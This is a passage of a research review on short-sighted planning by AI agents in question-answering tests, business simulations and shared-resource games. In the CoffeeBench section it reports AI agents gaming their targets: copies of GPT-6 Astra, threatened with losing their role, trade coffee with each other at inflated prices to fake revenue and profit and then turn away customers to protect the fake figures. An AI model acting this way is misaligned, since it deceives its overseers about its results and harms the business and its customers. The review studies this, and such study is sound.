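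To measure short-sightedness directly, the researchers marked some first moves as traps. A trap had one of the best immediate scores, but after taking it, the agent either could no longer reach the answer or needed a much longer path. Every question also had at least one first move that still led to the answer.

| Planning method | First move is a trap | Reaches the answer after a first error | Average step of first error |
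|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 55.6% | 5.4% | 1.6 |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 11.4% | 2.0 |
| Shallow lookahead (k = 2) | 23.6% | 22.4% | 2.8 |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 29.7% | 3.2 |

The step-by-step agent and shallow lookahead use the same scores, so comparing them best isolates the effect of looking ahead. One extra move of lookahead cut the trap rate by more than half. FLARE looks one move further but also scores paths differently, so its additional gain could come from either change.

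Beam search chose traps most often. It adds up immediate scores along a path, which amplifies their errors. Yet on the set of questions that take two to four moves, it answered 63% correctly, compared with 60% for the step-by-step agent, perhaps because it keeps backup paths. Shallow lookahead answered 67% correctly and FLARE 72%.

The planning methods did equally well once the researchers forced a correct first move, so most of lookahead's advantage seems to come from that one decision. Lookahead also mattered more than the choice of model. With FLARE, the small model LLaMA 3.1 8B beat GPT-4o choosing step by step in five of six comparisons and practically tied in the sixth. Giving the step-by-step agent more computation barely helped.

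Replanning at every step kept the tenant from ever leaving the flat, but it seems to have helped in simulated household tasks. A tree search that committed to its whole plan succeeded in 73.5% of tasks, about four percentage points less than FLARE, which replans after each move. A language model's scores for imagined paths are noisy, and an agent that commits to a whole plan can't correct for errors in the scores it used to choose that plan.

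These results are better evidence about planning methods than about current AI systems, since LLaMA 3.1 and GPT-4o date from 2024 and the researchers imposed the step-by-step rule on them. The questions are also short enough that looking three moves ahead covers most or all of the path, so the test can't show how FLARE would handle consequences 50 moves away. Even on these short questions, FLARE failed to recover from about 70% of its first errors. Wang and colleagues read samples of failed runs and found that FLARE's remaining failures came mainly from going in circles or stopping too soon.

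### The same problem on paper and in play

A model may also know how to plan but fail to do it when it has to act. Shen, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* with optimisation problems whose best answers they had already computed. In one kind of problem, a shop decides what to stock in each of several periods, with a single budget for all of them.

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a language model from Alibaba, received the problems in three forms. In the first, it read the whole problem and wrote down an answer. In the second, it received the same facts at the start but had to act period by period, using software tools. In the third, it also had to look up the facts itself. A score of 1 is the best possible result, and a score of 0 is no better than a simple default that looks nothing up and splits any shared budget evenly over the periods.

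| Form of the problem | Score before training | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Written out in full | 0.962 | 0.992 |
| Played, with all facts given at the start | 0.231 | 0.875 |
| Played, with facts to look up | 0.204 | 0.815 |

The scores are averages over five kinds of problem. Before training, the model could nearly always solve the problem on paper, but in play it did little better than the default. Missing information explains hardly any of the difference, because supplying all the facts raised the score by only 0.027.

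In one stocking task, the shop had 29 units of money for seven periods. The original model looked up all eight products and then wrote "For each period, find best combination". It spent 27 of the 29 units in the first three periods and scored 0. The trained model wrote that it needed to plan across all seven periods, worked out one plan for the whole budget and scored 1.

The training covered inventory control, delivery routes and negotiation but no stocking problems, and it rewarded the model only for the result of a whole episode. That fits the idea that scoring can determine how far ahead an agent plans. The model learned to make its money last after practising on complete tasks, unlike the machine operator, who learned to wreck the machine in three-period practice sessions.

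The training also corrected faults other than short sight. In another pair of runs, the original model started spending after looking up only four of the eight products. In a third pair, it found the best option after a few inspections but still paid for all 14, at a total cost of 134, and finished about 41 behind. The trained model stopped after eight inspections and finished 66 ahead. Shen and colleagues offer these cases as illustrations and do not estimate how common each fault is.

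The fall from 0.962 to 0.231 must therefore have several causes. An agent that acts period by period has to use its tools correctly and keep track of changes, as well as plan. In problems about where to open facilities, the periods did not affect one another, so a short planning horizon could do no harm. The original model still scored only 0.390 when acting period by period, compared with 1.000 on paper, partly because it could look up only some of the facts. On stocking problems, its score fell from 0.432 with six products and five periods to 0.085 with eleven of each, but this change added products as well as periods.

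The training also helped on a longer task that Shen and colleagues had not designed for the training, a simulated online business that runs for 365 days. Over five runs, the average final balance rose from 54,294 to 182,844, and bankruptcies fell from one to none. A copy of the model given the same amount of training on another team's tasks also avoided bankruptcy but ended with about as much money as the original model, which suggests that staying solvent and using money well are different skills.

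### Businesses whose costs arrive late

Several research groups have built simulated businesses in which an agent's early decisions can hurt it later. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent $200,000 to run a start-up for a year. Each completed job raises the pay of every employee assigned to it, so assigning all the staff to every job finishes the work sooner but increases the payroll for the rest of the year. Working repeatedly for the same client can eventually halve the effort its jobs take. However, about a third of the clients hide how much work they want, and a missed deadline costs the agent 35% of the advertised fee.

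*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) simulates a software company that starts with $1 million and no customers and runs for 500 days. The company pays for advertising and research immediately, but the revenue may take weeks to arrive. Poor service leads to cancelled subscriptions and a worse reputation later.

*Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes EnterpriseArena, a simulation in which an agent manages the finances of a consumer lender for 132 months. Each month the agent can close the books to get an accurate picture of the company, ask for outside money, or do nothing. Money takes one to six months to arrive, and conditions turn bad around months 40 to 60 without a forecast, so the agent has to raise money long before it seems to need any.

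In *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026), six AI agents run two farms, two coffee roasters and two retailers that trade with one another for 90 days. The model under test runs one roaster. Its bills normally fall due 30 days after delivery, and its roasted coffee spoils after 21 days. It can also buy extra roasting capacity, which pays off only if it buys early and can sell the extra output.

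| Simulation | Starting money | Best model | All models | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YC-Bench (April 2026) | $200,000 | Claude Opus 4.6, average of $1.27 million at the end | 5 of 12 made a profit on average; 14 of 36 runs went bankrupt | |
| CEO-Bench (mid-2026) | $1 million | Claude Fable 5, $12.6 million at the end of its best run | 3 of 16 made a profit in their best run; 25 of 48 runs went bankrupt | Fixed rules: $15.8 million |
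| EnterpriseArena (March 2026) | $15 million | Qwen3.5-9B, survived 80% of runs | 16% of runs survived | Two finance professionals: both survived |
| CoffeeBench (late 2026) | $7,000 | Claude Sonnet 5.5, average profit of $15,925 | 7 of 8 made a profit on average | Fixed rules: average profit of $3,163 |

(The 16% is the overall figure that Han and colleagues give. The survival rates they list for the eleven models average about 19%.)

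Only CoffeeBench includes models from late 2026, so the other three sets of scores may well understate what AI agents can do now. Results also varied a lot between runs of the same model. In CEO-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol finished one run with $11.3 million and went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two.

The fixed rules that beat every model in CEO-Bench involve no lookahead. They keep prices constant, concentrate advertising on a few groups of customers and adjust capacity to recent use. But Chen and colleagues had chosen the settings by trying many combinations in the simulator. Like the program that counts two runs and then services the machine, the rules relied on someone having already found out what would happen later.

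### What else can bankrupt a business

An agent that plans far ahead can still go bankrupt if it loses information, believes something false or fails to carry out its plan. The logs contain many examples of all three, so a bankruptcy alone does not prove that the agent failed to think ahead.

Agents may forget earlier events because two of the simulations limit their access to their own history. In YC-Bench, the agent sees only its last 20 turns and whatever it has written in its notes. In CEO-Bench, the software clears the agent's history at the start of each simulated week and leaves it one file of notes. An agent that has forgotten which client cheated it may accept that client's next job, even if it plans far ahead. He et al. found that use of the notes was the strongest predictor of success. Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote its notes about 34 times per run. In two thirds of all runs, the agent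 never wrote down a client to avoid.

Giving agents a longer memory does not keep improving their results, which suggests that forgetting is not the whole problem. He et al. let four models see 30, 40 or 50 turns instead of 20. Three did best with 30 turns and worse with more. One of these, GPT-5.4 Mini, more than doubled its final funds when it went from 20 turns to 30. The fourth, GPT-5.4, did best with 20. In CoffeeBench, the agents kept their full history up to a very large limit, and the best model still earned about six times as much as some of the others.

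Many agents also acted on beliefs that they had not checked. Untrustworthy clients accounted for 47% of the bankruptcies in YC-Bench. An agent that trusted these clients would have accepted their jobs even if it had planned the whole year in detail. In EnterpriseArena, Qwen3.5-397B repeatedly ran forecasts but never closed the books. It formed an optimistic plan in the first month, kept confirming it with new forecasts, and put off raising money until the cash had almost run out. The agent resembles the planner that looks all 30 periods ahead but believes that the machine never breaks.

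GPT-5.4 failed the same simulation by doing almost nothing. It looked around in the first month, then took no action in 99% of months. On average, its cash peaked at about $39 million and ran out after 43 months, so the company must have looked healthy for a long time. The two finance professionals closed the books in 94% of months and asked for money in only 3%. They built up more than $150 million in the first 20 months or so, well before the downturn. This shows foresight, but they may not have planned more steps ahead than the models did. People with 8 and 14 years in corporate finance know that good times end and that money is easiest to raise before one needs it, and this knowledge can serve the same purpose as a good terminal value.

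In other runs, the agent reached the right conclusion and then ignored it. On its seventh turn in one run of YC-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote itself a rule to do one job at a time. On the eighth it accepted four jobs, and across its runs it averaged about seven at once. Of the failed jobs that He and colleagues examined, 41% would have succeeded with the whole staff assigned to them. Every model's instructions recommended running several jobs at once, which may partly explain this. Grok 4.20 noted that its money would last another month. With six days of money left, it accepted a job from a client whose jobs it had always failed. By looking further ahead, these agents would only have learned what was already in their notes. Gemini 3 Flash repeated the same four commands every turn, put all its staff on each job and almost never took notes. It avoided bankruptcy in every run and finished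 with nearly four times as much money as Sonnet 4.6.

*Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) found the same range of faults when 15 models each ran a wholesale business ten times, starting with $80,000. About half of the runs (51%) lost money. Some agents were too timid, such as Qwen 3.7 Max, which used only 22% of its starting money while daily running costs continued. MiniMax M3 bought stock that it could not sell. In one run, MiniMax M2.5 recognised that delivery costs differed between countries but still charged the same price for each product everywhere, and 98 of its 142 orders failed to cover their costs. The model also averaged $51,750 in fines for trading without the required approvals. Of these faults, the fines are the most likely to reflect short-sighted planning, because an agent has to apply for approval some time before it wants to sell, but a model that never read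 the rules would have been fined too.

The software around a model can also affect how well it does. Chen and colleagues ran Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol through their makers' own coding tools, Claude Code and Codex, instead of a minimal set of commands. Both models did worse. They also took far fewer turns per simulated day, so they used whatever planning ability they had less often.

### How much is left for short sight to explain

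Some evidence does point to a short planning horizon. Every model in YC-Bench received instructions explaining that repeated work for one client makes later jobs easier. The most successful models concentrated on one or two clients early in the year, while most of the others accepted jobs from any client and never built up enough trust to benefit. These models had been given the rule, but they may have misjudged how large the benefit was, or intended to specialise and not done so.

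Chen and colleagues tried to measure foresight by asking each agent every week how much cash it would have four weeks later. In the first four weeks, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 made much more accurate forecasts than Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20, all three of which went bankrupt in every run. The two stronger models also wrote more contingency plans, judging by how often they used the word "if". Both measures are indirect. For example, an agent that thinks ahead can still forecast badly because it misunderstands the business.

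Shortening the task should help an agent whose main weakness is a short horizon. Chen and colleagues cut their simulation to 50 days, and no model they tested finished with more than its starting $1 million. This is evidence against distant consequences being the only difficulty, but the test is confounded because 50 days leaves little time for spending on growth to pay off. An agent that invests anyway has failed to plan for the deadline, which is a different mistake from considering only the next reward.

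A deadline also makes some behaviour look worse than it is. In its best run, GPT-5.6 Sol let its number of customers fall to zero by day 420. Only the cash on day 500 counted, so running the company down at some point made sense. Sol may have started too early, since Claude Fable 5 kept its customers into the final week and ended with more cash.

A proper test would change only an agent's lookahead, as Wang and colleagues did with their questions. These business experiments did not do that, but such a test is possible. Pan and colleagues can save a run of their simulation at any point, including the agent's files and everything it has seen, and restart it with a different agent or plan. Someone could restart a failing business several months before its bankruptcy, once with more lookahead and once with better notes, and compare the results.

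### Looking ahead to the wrong date

CoffeeBench contains a clearer case of agents that harmed their own business by planning carefully. In the main experiment, the models differed mostly in how well they traded. Claude Sonnet 5.5 offered the farmers on average 15% less than they asked, while the other models offered 2% to 9% less. It paid about $4 per kilogram for beans that cost the others $5 to $7. Sugiura and colleagues point out that much of this advantage came at the farms' expense.

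They then gave both roasters a 30-day target and told them they would lose their role if they missed it. Given a revenue target of $20,000, GPT-6 Astra proposed that the two rivals sell each other coffee at prices far above the market. When another copy of Astra ran the rival firm, the two made such a trade in all three runs. In one run, each sold the other 30 kg at $1,000 per kilogram, about 60 times the market price, and recorded $30,000 of revenue. Claude Sonnet 5.5, given the same target, refused every such proposal.

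Sugiura and colleagues also tried a profit target of $8,000, with accounts that valued unsold stock at its purchase price. Two copies of Astra each sold the other a kilogram of green coffee for $12,000. Each recorded a profit of almost $12,000, and neither had to pay before the 30 days were over. A week later, one of the firms turned away orders from both retailers, because roasting coffee for them would have used up the $12,000 kilogram, and its price would then have been recorded as a cost.

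The agent had planned up to the last day that counted, and nothing in its instructions gave it a reason to care about the day after, so the rejected orders alone could wrongly suggest that it was short-sighted. The machine operator whose shift ends after three periods is in the same position. A longer lookahead would not have saved the rejected orders, but changes to the rules did help. When the accounts marked unsold stock down to recent market prices, trades at inflated prices became rare, although the two copies of Astra found a smaller scheme that exploited how the accounts set those market prices. Adding one sentence to the instructions, either a warning of an audit or a ban on fraud, stopped the inflated trades.

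### Simulated days and task time horizons

A person could work through CEO-Bench's 500 simulated days in far less than 500 days, so it is not a 500-day task in the sense of METR's task time horizon. Placing it on METR's scale would require timing skilled people at it and deciding what counts as success. If success only meant reaching day 500, Qwen 3.7 Max would have a perfect record across its three runs, but its best run ended with only $365,000 of the original $1 million.

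The length of a simulation is a poor guide to its difficulty. Most models made money over 90 days of trading coffee, but none did in 50 days of running the software company. Because time horizons differ so much between kinds of work, a model that can finish long programming tasks may still run a business badly. Likewise, a bankruptcy in one of these simulations does not imply a short task time horizon. Neither a time horizon nor a simulation result shows how many steps the model considered before it acted. The trap rates in the question-answering test come closest to measuring that, because the researchers set the number of steps.

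## Experiments with AI agents that share a scarce resource

Groups of AI agents often use up a renewable resource that they all depend on, even when each agent would have done better by holding back. Researchers can't tell from the decline alone whether the agents ignored later rounds, forgot how many others were drawing on the stock, or all reached for the same thing at once. Several experiments partly separate these causes and suggest that foresight often matters less than how the experimenters divide the resource and the information about it.

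### GovSim and its doubling fishery

Much of this work follows GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024. Five agents built on language models share a lake that can hold 100 units of fish. In each round they decide privately how much to catch, and the fish they leave double in number, up to the limit of 100. If fewer than five units remain, the stock collapses and the game ends. A full lake can therefore supply 50 units a round, or 10 per agent, indefinitely. Two other versions of the game concern grazing and pollution. In the original tests, most groups destroyed the stock. Borah (2026) recounts in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* that most failures came from an inability to reason about the long-term consequences of a harvest.

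The steps an agent reasons through before acting make a large difference. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, ran GovSim without any messages between the agents and always with the same model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. They changed only the reasoning steps:

| Reasoning steps | Average share of the 12 rounds survived | Average total harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Infer the others' intentions and plan around them | 16% | 117 |
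| Judge the situation and act | 27% | 155 |
| Predict the others' next actions and respond | 32% | 207 |
| Reject any choice that rests on an arbitrary convention | 59% | 342 |
| Work out whether the agents share the stock, then divide it (Theory of Scene) | 85% | 400 |

A group that took 50 units in each of 12 rounds would harvest 600. In the pollution version, agents that tried to infer each other's intentions took the whole stock in the first round of each of the 50 games.

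Many of the agents that took too much had thought about the future. In the grazing version, agents using two of the simpler methods worked out how much they had to leave for the stock to recover fully, so they asked for half. That would be right for a sole owner, but they did not account for the other four agents, who were doing the same calculation. Agents that predicted their rivals' behaviour made a different mistake: they expected heavy grazing and tried to graze first. Looking further ahead would not by itself correct either mistake.

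Yuan and colleagues also ran games of 120 rounds. In the fishery, the Theory of Scene agents kept the stock full until the end of the game, when emptying it no longer had any downside for them. Half of their runs had collapsed by round 12 in the grazing version and by round 28 in the pollution version. The groups that collapsed had harvested almost exactly the sustainable half of the stock each round, until they divided all of it among themselves in a single round.

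If this slip is equally likely in every round, about a 6% chance per round would end half the games by round 12, and a 2.4% chance would end half by round 28. The agents already had a good plan and had carried it out many times, so the slip is a failure of execution.

### Draining a shared energy reserve

A lake whose stock doubles each round can recover within a few rounds from almost any level above the threshold. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested a stock that recovers more slowly the emptier it gets. Four copies of one model each manage the electricity of a customer who generates and uses power. Each customer needs 10 kWh a night, 3 kWh of which the agent can switch off. By day, each agent has 7.25 kWh to spare, which it can store in its own battery or give to a shared reserve. This is 2.75 kWh less than the customer needs at night,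 so the four together want 11 kWh a night from the reserve. If the reserve can't meet all the requests, every agent gets the same fraction of what it asked for and buys expensive grid power for any demand still unmet.

The reserve holds up to 60 kWh and starts at 30. Each day it gains

r × S × (1 − S/60),

where S is the amount in the reserve and r is the renewal rate. The gain is largest when the reserve is half full and falls to zero when it is empty or full. The most productive level is therefore 30 kWh, and the gain at that level is the maximum sustainable yield. (Heavy use also wears down the reserve's capacity a little.) In the main experiment, the researchers changed only r, which set the ratio of demand to peak renewal. They then measured the reserve gap, the average share by which the reserve fell short of its most productive level at the end of each night. A gap of 0 means that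 it never fell short, and a gap of 1 means that it was always empty. The averages over ten runs of 24 rounds were:

| Demand ÷ peak renewal | Peak renewal (kWh) | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 13.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 11.00 | 0 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 10.00 | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 |
| 1.2 | 9.17 | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 |

The groups kept the reserve healthy as long as renewal could match demand, but every model began to drain it once demand was higher. At a ratio of 1.1, the average reserve fell below its most productive level between rounds 8 and 12, depending on the model. At 1.2, this happened between rounds 5 and 7, and 29 of the 30 runs later emptied the reserve almost completely. An empty reserve can't recover until the agents give it some of their own power.

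The agents could have kept the reserve from running out with a small cut in demand. At a ratio of 1.2, demand exceeds peak renewal by 1.83 kWh a night, so each agent needed to switch off only about 0.46 kWh of its flexible demand, or slightly more to allow for wear. Once the reserve was empty, each agent was short of 2.75 kWh every night. Ten nights without the reserve would leave about 110 kWh of demand unmet, but Grok's agents bought an average of only 28 kWh of grid power over a whole run, so they presumably did switch off flexible demand after it was too late to save the reserve.

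Each agent had instructions to keep its own customer supplied throughout the run. The instructions did not include a request to cooperate, but they did include a warning that drawing the reserve down heavily would reduce its capacity for everyone, "including you". The agents could not communicate and did not know when the run would end. They also had no record of earlier rounds, so they could not watch the reserve decline.

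### Inferring impatience

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested whether rivalry alone could explain the decline of the reserve, as it can in a fishery. Using the open-access and planner benchmarks from fishery economics, they calculated what four self-interested optimisers would do under the same rules. With a discount factor of 0.95, the optimisers never let the reserve fall below its most productive level. With 0.90, they drained it, leaving gaps of 0.356 and 0.582 at the two scarce ratios. GPT's gaps lie between the optimisers' gaps at 0.91 and 0.92, Gemini's lie between those at 0.90 and 0.91, and Grok's are close to those at 0.90. The researchers conclude that the groups behaved like impatient optimisers.

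The calculation is good evidence that patient agents can compete for this reserve without draining it. That evidence is limited because each optimiser had to follow one fixed rule throughout and the search for an equilibrium was approximate. The inferred discount factor is much weaker evidence of how the models decide.

An agent that matches the optimiser with a discount factor of 0.90 could have that discount factor or almost any lower one, as Grok's results show. Consider four agents that ignore the future, fill their batteries by day and request each night whatever demand the batteries can't cover. Under the experiment's equations, at a ratio of 1.2, their requests over the first 12 rounds average 1.11 times peak renewal, the reserve is empty in round 14, and the gap is about 0.58. Grok's requests also averaged 1.11 times peak renewal, its runs emptied the reserve after 14.3 rounds on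 average, and its gap was 0.576. Agents that ignore the future therefore fit Grok's behaviour about as well as optimisers with a discount factor of 0.90, which have an effective horizon of ten rounds. Those optimisers already seem to take everything they need, so a lower discount factor would hardly change the curve.

The inferred discount factors also change with the environment, which would not happen if the models had a stable preference for the present. In another condition, the researchers made the reserve renew faster and raised demand to keep the ratio at 1.2. Optimisers with a discount factor of 0.90 left a gap of 0.193, while the three models left gaps of 0.630 to 0.717. GPT had looked like an optimiser with a discount factor above 0.91, but matching its behaviour in this condition would require one below 0.90.

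Some of the apparent impatience could be reasonable. An agent that values every round equally but believes the run has a 10% chance of stopping after each one should plan with a discount factor of 0.90. These agents didn't know how long their run would last, and about ten rounds would have been a sensible guess.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues accept that limited planning, a poor understanding of how the reserve renews, or a failure to coordinate could all have produced the same curves. Their test of extra reasoning helps a little to separate these explanations. When the models had more room to reason at a ratio of 1.2, Gemini's gap fell from 0.455 to 0.102, while GPT's and Grok's did not improve. If Gemini's agents had simply given later rounds less weight, reasoning for longer should not have changed their choices, so they had probably computed too little. The cause remains open for the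 other two models. All three models are fairly small or inexpensive, and stronger ones may do better.

### Capacity and population

The ratio of demand to renewal determined whether the energy reserve lasted. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, found a similar threshold in a game with no reserve. Seven agents repeatedly decide whether to try to use a resource, such as a set of charging points, that has room for one to six of them. If too many try, it is overloaded.

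The simplest agents tossed a weighted coin. In more sophisticated populations, the agents were different language models and adjusted their behaviour by trial and error. In the most sophisticated version, they also formed groups with agents that behaved like them. When the resource had room for less than about half the population, the coin-tossers caused the fewest overloads. When it had room for more than about half, the sophisticated populations did better and almost never overloaded it.

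The threshold follows from the size of the groups. The seven agents usually split into two groups of three and one loner, and the two groups tend to make opposite choices. Either group fits when there are four or more places, but when there are only one or two, a group overloads the resource whenever it moves together. Forming groups still helped when places were scarce, because without them even more agents could move at once. In a test with 15 agents, forming groups reduced overloads by 11.9 percentage points when there was room for 40% of the agents and increased them by 8.9 points when there was room for 67%.

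The comparison favours the coin-tossing agents in one respect, because Johnson set each one to try with a probability equal to the number of places divided by the number of agents, and the other agents never had either number. With one place for seven agents, this rule overloads the resource in about 26% of rounds.

In the same setting, the most elaborate population overloaded the resource in 91.5% of rounds, yet agents that followed their own forecasts won 84.2% of the time. After an overload, every agent that stayed away gains a point and every agent that tried to use the resource loses one. The successful agents won by forecasting that demand would be too high and staying away.

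These results provide little evidence about planning. The agents are tiny language models, with 124 million to 410 million parameters, that only continue a list of past demand figures. Outside code turns each forecast into a random choice between two actions. Nothing carries over from one round to the next except the agents' habits, so looking ahead would gain them little. Johnson reports that GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse than the tiny models in the same game, which at least suggests that the problem is not confined to weak forecasters.

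### Capacity that nobody uses

Agents that act alike can also leave a resource idle. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave each of 16 agents one computing job to finish before a deadline. Server B could process two jobs a round. Server A was down at first but recovered after two rounds and could then process six. The shared status report was two rounds out of date, so it still listed A as unavailable after A had recovered.

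In one test, the researchers started from a history in which every agent had tried only B. With the basic instructions or a reminder of the rules, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 never tried A in 1,152 decisions. Adding a 69-word explanation that A could recover and a more detailed status report raised the share of agents trying A to 58% for Luna and 99% for Haiku. The agents had missed an opportunity because they did not know that A's capacity could recover after being reported as zero.

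Sharing news of a success at A led to the opposite mistake. Nine jobs remained in the final round, and the two servers could have completed eight. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Luna and Haiku sent nearly every job to A, which completed about six while B was idle. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite favoured B, the smaller server, and completed 4.9 jobs on average.

Neither a short planning horizon nor selfishness can explain this. There was no later round to plan for, and if eight other agents choose A, a ninth has a two-in-three chance of success there but is certain to succeed at B. The agents had received identical information and couldn't know which of them should switch. If each had independently chosen A with a probability of about 74%, they would have completed 7.4 jobs on average. When Luna and Haiku had two rounds left instead of one, crowding into A didn't lose them any jobs, because A could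 process the rejected ones in the next round.

### Larger groups

When more agents share a resource, each one notices less harm from its own overuse. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which n agents harvest a stock S. An agent that shows restraint takes S/(2n), and one that harvests intensively takes twice as much. A full stock renews itself completely if every agent shows restraint, but a single round in which every agent harvests intensively depletes it permanently.

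If the stock is full and one agent harvests intensively while the rest hold back, the stock next round is 84% of capacity in a group of four agents and more than 99% in a group of 64. The greedy agent doubles its harvest in both cases, but in the larger group it can barely detect the damage to the stock, even if it looks many rounds ahead.

Willis and colleagues asked three models to write strategies for this game and two others, first in words and then as code. Some strategies were meant to serve the group and others only the agent itself. The researchers then simulated 512 users who tend to copy whichever model and attitude earned more. In larger groups, the selfish strategies came to dominate and the overall results were poor. Because the models made no decisions during play, games with hundreds of agents are practical to run, and a developer can inspect each strategy before using it.

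Yuan and colleagues increased the number of agents in GovSim from 5 to 100 without enlarging the stock. By 50 agents, groups using the other methods had nearly collapsed, while Theory of Scene groups still lasted more than half of the 12 rounds in two of the three versions. At 100 agents, the sustainable share is half a unit each, but agents can only take whole units. The stock then survives only if half of them take one unit and the other half take nothing, which rules out an equal division.

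### Unequal rights to the stock

Giving one agent greater rights could in principle protect a shared stock, since a sole owner bears all the losses from overuse. Borah tested this with four agents who share a pool of $120. Whatever they leave doubles each round, up to a maximum of $120, so together they can take $60 a round without shrinking the pool. In the equal version, each agent may take up to $30. In a second version, a "boss" has the same limit but chooses last, after seeing what the other three took. In a third, a "king" also chooses last and may take everything that is left. In a fourth, the king also tells the others the size of the pool and may lie about it.

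Across eleven models, the share of games that lasted all 12 rounds was 34.5% lower with a boss than among equals, 72.7% lower with a king, and 87.3% lower with a king who could lie. GPT-5 sustained the pool in every game among equals and with a boss, but in none with a king. GPT-4o sustained it in every game with an honest king, and its kings took little until the final round.

Emptying the pool is usually a mistake for the king, even if he cares only about his own earnings. In each round, an agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what the group leaves behind. Suppose the other three agents take $15 each from a full pool, leaving $75. If the king also takes $15, he earns $5 from his share and $15 from the $60 left behind, and the pool refills. If he takes all $75, he earns $25 and the game ends. A king who plans only one round ahead therefore empties the pool, but one who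 plans two rounds ahead waits, because he can earn $20 now and $25 in the next round.

GPT-4o-mini's kings took 96% of what the others left and ended the game almost immediately. Yet when the model answered written questions about the same rules, it named a sustainable amount every time. All six models that Borah questioned also chose a sustainable strategy over immediate maximum extraction at least 92% of the time. The gap between the model's answers and its play resembles what Shen and colleagues found. Their model solved written stocking problems but overspent when it had to act period by period. The kings' behavior is stronger evidence of short-sighted choice than the draining of the energy reserve, because a king has so little competitive reason to take everything.

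The other agents sometimes helped deplete the pool. Llama-3.3-70B's kings took only 40% of what the others had left, yet the pool lasted just two rounds, so the other three agents must have taken far too much. Unequal rights let the king destroy the stock alone, and if the others expected it to take whatever remained, they had no reason to hold back, however many rounds ahead they considered.

### Agents that pay for their own thinking

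Computation can itself be the scarce resource. In *The Energy Society* (2026), by Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, five agents lose energy for every token (roughly, a word or part of a word) they generate. The agents earn energy by answering exam questions worth 200, 500 or 800 units, and those that answer the same question correctly split the reward. An agent that runs out of energy shuts down until another agent donates some.

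Larger models use more units per token, and they also write more. When each agent worked for itself, the three smallest models used between 104 and 140 units a day and survived all 30 days. The two larger ones used 330 and 451 units a day and first ran out after an average of 14 and 5 days, respectively. When the researchers set the same rate per token for every model, the larger models still used the most units, but all five survived.

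Agents coordinated better when they discussed each day's choices beforehand, choosing the same question about 13 times per run instead of 21. But discussion also used up budget, and the two larger models lasted longer without it, at 27 and 16 days. Planning with others is useful only if it doesn't exhaust the budget it is meant to protect.

When the agents worked for the group's total energy, the smaller ones also began losing energy by donating it to revive the larger ones, which earned only 0.45 and 0.36 units for every unit they spent. One small agent spent 29% of its turns donating and was active for an average of 24 days instead of all 30. The donors could see the other agents' recent results, so they had the information to predict that a revived agent probably would not earn the energy back, though they may have expected it to. All the models were small, with 4 billion to 9 billion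 parameters, and each condition had only five runs, so chance could have affected the results considerably.

### Talk, laws and prompts

None of these experiments isolates the effect of talking about a shared stock, but one shows that talk alone is not enough. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), Rehm lets the agents in a GovSim fishery discuss their catches in every version of the game. In some versions, they can also write laws as short computer programs, test them and vote on them. The programs then enforce catch limits, fines, payments or even the removal of a member. Each of the five agents needs seven units of fish a round, or 35 in total. Over 40 runs with eight models, the share that lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving was:

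| State of the lake | Talk only | Talk and laws |
|---|---|---|
| Enough fish, with some to spare | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Just enough over the whole game | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Too few for five agents | 0% | 2.5% |

Laws seem to help when there is enough for everyone, though the improvement is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. They barely help in games where, by the end, the lake can sustainably supply only 28 units a round, enough for four of the five agents. The agents often proposed removing someone but rarely passed such a law. In a controlled test, 8% of votes supported a removal that would take effect at once and named its victim, while 55% supported the same removal when it would happen only in a later crisis. The agents could see that the group was too large, but most would not act when they had to vote on a named victim.

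Two changes each raised the survival rate in the poorest lake to 27.5%. The first let the models reason for longer, and the group shrank in all 11 successful runs. The second started the game with 100 units in a common treasury, enough to cover the final shortage of seven units a round for 14 rounds. Ten of the 11 groups that survived with the treasury kept all five members. Letting one agent pass laws by itself raised the survival rate to only 15%.

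A written rule can be much simpler if the agents only need to spread out. Ezaki and colleagues gave each agent a private random number and told those with a number below 0.22 to use server B and the rest to use server A. Sol and Haiku followed the rule exactly and completed 7.46 jobs on average. Sol benefited from the numbers even without the rule, completing 7.25 jobs instead of 6 when each agent received a different one. When all the agents in a group received the same number, it completed only 5.12. Haiku ignored the numbers unless a rule told it how to use them. Telling Luna and Haiku how many competitors they had did not reliably reduce the crowding.

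Prompting agents to consider later rounds has had mixed results. The agents in the energy experiment had read that heavy use would reduce their own future supply, but still drained the reserve. Borah cites a study by Nguyen and colleagues (2025) in which agents that explicitly considered future consequences preserved a shared stock better than short-sighted agents. Theory of Scene worked well in GovSim without instructing agents to look further ahead. It had the agents determine whether they were sharing the stock and what each one's part was. When Yuan and colleagues removed the step about each agent's part, the agents divided the full stock instead of the sustainable harvest, and average survival fell from 85% to 58% of the rounds.

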